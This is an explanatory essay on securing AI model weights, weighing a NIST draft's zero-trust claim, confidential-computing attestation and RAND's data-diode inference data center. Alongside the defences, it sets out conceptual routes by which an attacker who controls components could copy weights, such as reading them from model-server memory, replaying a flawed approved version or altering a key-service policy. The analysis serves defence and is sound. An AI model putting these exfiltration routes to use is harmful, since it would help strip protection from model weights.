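The company should also send its audit logs to a system that cluster administrators can't change. Otherwise, a single dishonest administrator could copy the weights and delete the record.

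### NIST's claim about zero trust

Zero trust is a security approach in which every user, device and program must prove its identity and permission for each request, even inside the company's network. Mutual TLS and authorization policies are common ways to implement it. Guo and Tomlinson claim in their July 2026 draft for NIST that zero trust still "prevents an attacker from accessing or stealing the AI model itself" when someone has taken over one component.

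The example cluster is a good test of this claim. The table covers the case where all the company's rules are in force and the attacker finds no second flaw.

| Compromised component | Can the attacker query the model? | Can the attacker copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Test dashboard | No | No |
| Gateway | Yes, through the chat application | No |
| Router | Yes, directly | No |
| Download job | No | Yes, from the object store |
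| Model server or its node | Yes | Yes, half from memory and possibly the rest from the object store |
| istiod or API server | Yes | Yes |

The claim is true for the dashboard. For the gateway and the router, it is true of stealing the weights but not of "accessing" the model, because the purpose of both is to pass questions to the model. The claim is false for the last three rows.

Zero-trust policies can limit which components get access, but they can't withhold access that a component needs to do its job. A model server must have the weights in memory to run the model, so an attacker who controls the server can read them immediately, without making any request that a policy could refuse. Egress rules and bandwidth caps can slow the attacker's transfer of the weights out of the network.

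The claim would be correct if it were only that zero trust reduces the number of components whose compromise exposes the weights. The draft also recommends combining zero trust with hardware security, in particular confidential computing, which is meant for cases where someone controls the machine.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a model server in such an environment can get its weights:

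1. The company encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key management service, which releases it only under a set policy.
2. A node starts the protected environment. The hardware isolates its memory and turns off debugging tools that could reveal what is inside.
3. The hardware calculates hashes of the software in the environment and signs them. The signed document, called an attestation, also contains a public key that the environment has just created.
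4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the new public key and sends it back.
5. The environment decrypts the weights' key, downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the main processor encrypts the weights again before sending them to the accelerator. The accelerator decrypts them in a protected region of its own memory, and its hardware blocks the host from reading that region.

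If all this works, an attacker who controls the node finds only encrypted weights in its main memory and on its disk. If they steal a storage credential, they get an encrypted file they can't use. Companies can run such environments on Kubernetes with Kata Containers' new accelerator support.

The attestation proves which software started, but that software can still have flaws. If the company runs vLLM inside the environment, an attacker who exploits vLLM through a permitted request also gets inside, where the decrypted weights are. CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in how vLLM handles prompt embeddings, could have allowed this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise keeping the software in the environment to a minimum, but a modern model server depends on PyTorch and many other libraries.

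An attacker can also target the key service. A cloud provider's service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker with a stolen administrator account can change its policy, as described above. The company can instead run its own key service on a separate machine, but it must then build one that checks attestations correctly. A third option is to create the key inside the protected environment and keep it there. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's 2024 report effectively requires this at SL4 and SL5.

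If the company replaces an approved version because of a flaw but leaves the old version's hashes in the key policy, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and receive the weights. An attacker who compromises the build system can put malicious code into the approved version itself.

Current accelerators also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. One remedy they consider promising is to run only fixed sequences of operations verified not to leak the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a related design, an accelerator with a limited set of instructions for inference and no general-purpose commands that could copy the weights.

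According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPUs did not yet have this protection when it was written, and weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that holds them. The hypothetical company has to protect the RDMA link between its two nodes separately, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover connections between accelerators.

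Physical attacks are the hardest to stop. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the usual US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written to address attacks by the most capable states. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against those states will take 18 months to four years.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building designed only to run trained models and protect them at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions and connects them with data diodes, links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. It calls for checking critical components, including the protocols between partitions, with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a design meets its specification. It also limits each component to the features it needs.

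A data diode doesn't depend on a network policy, so an attacker who takes over the API server can't reverse it. An attacker in the partition that receives questions could send data toward the model but couldn't receive anything back over the same link. Answers would have to leave by a different link, where the operator can inspect them and limit their volume.

Ordinary network software doesn't work over such a link, because TCP connections and TLS handshakes need messages in both directions. The company couldn't extend its service mesh across a diode, and would need special software on each side to pass on questions and answers.

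RAND also lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as constraints that prevent general use of the design. A company that updates vLLM every few weeks to fix flaws or support a new model couldn't use it. Fixed software is safer when it is small and verified, but any remaining flaw is harder to fix. RAND recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

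According to RAND, operators can build secure data centers now with proven technology, even though chips that resist physical attacks by states are still years away. Both claims may be true, because strict control over who can enter the building makes the chips' own tamper resistance less important. But a center that relies on guards and locked doors also depends more on the trustworthiness of the people allowed inside.
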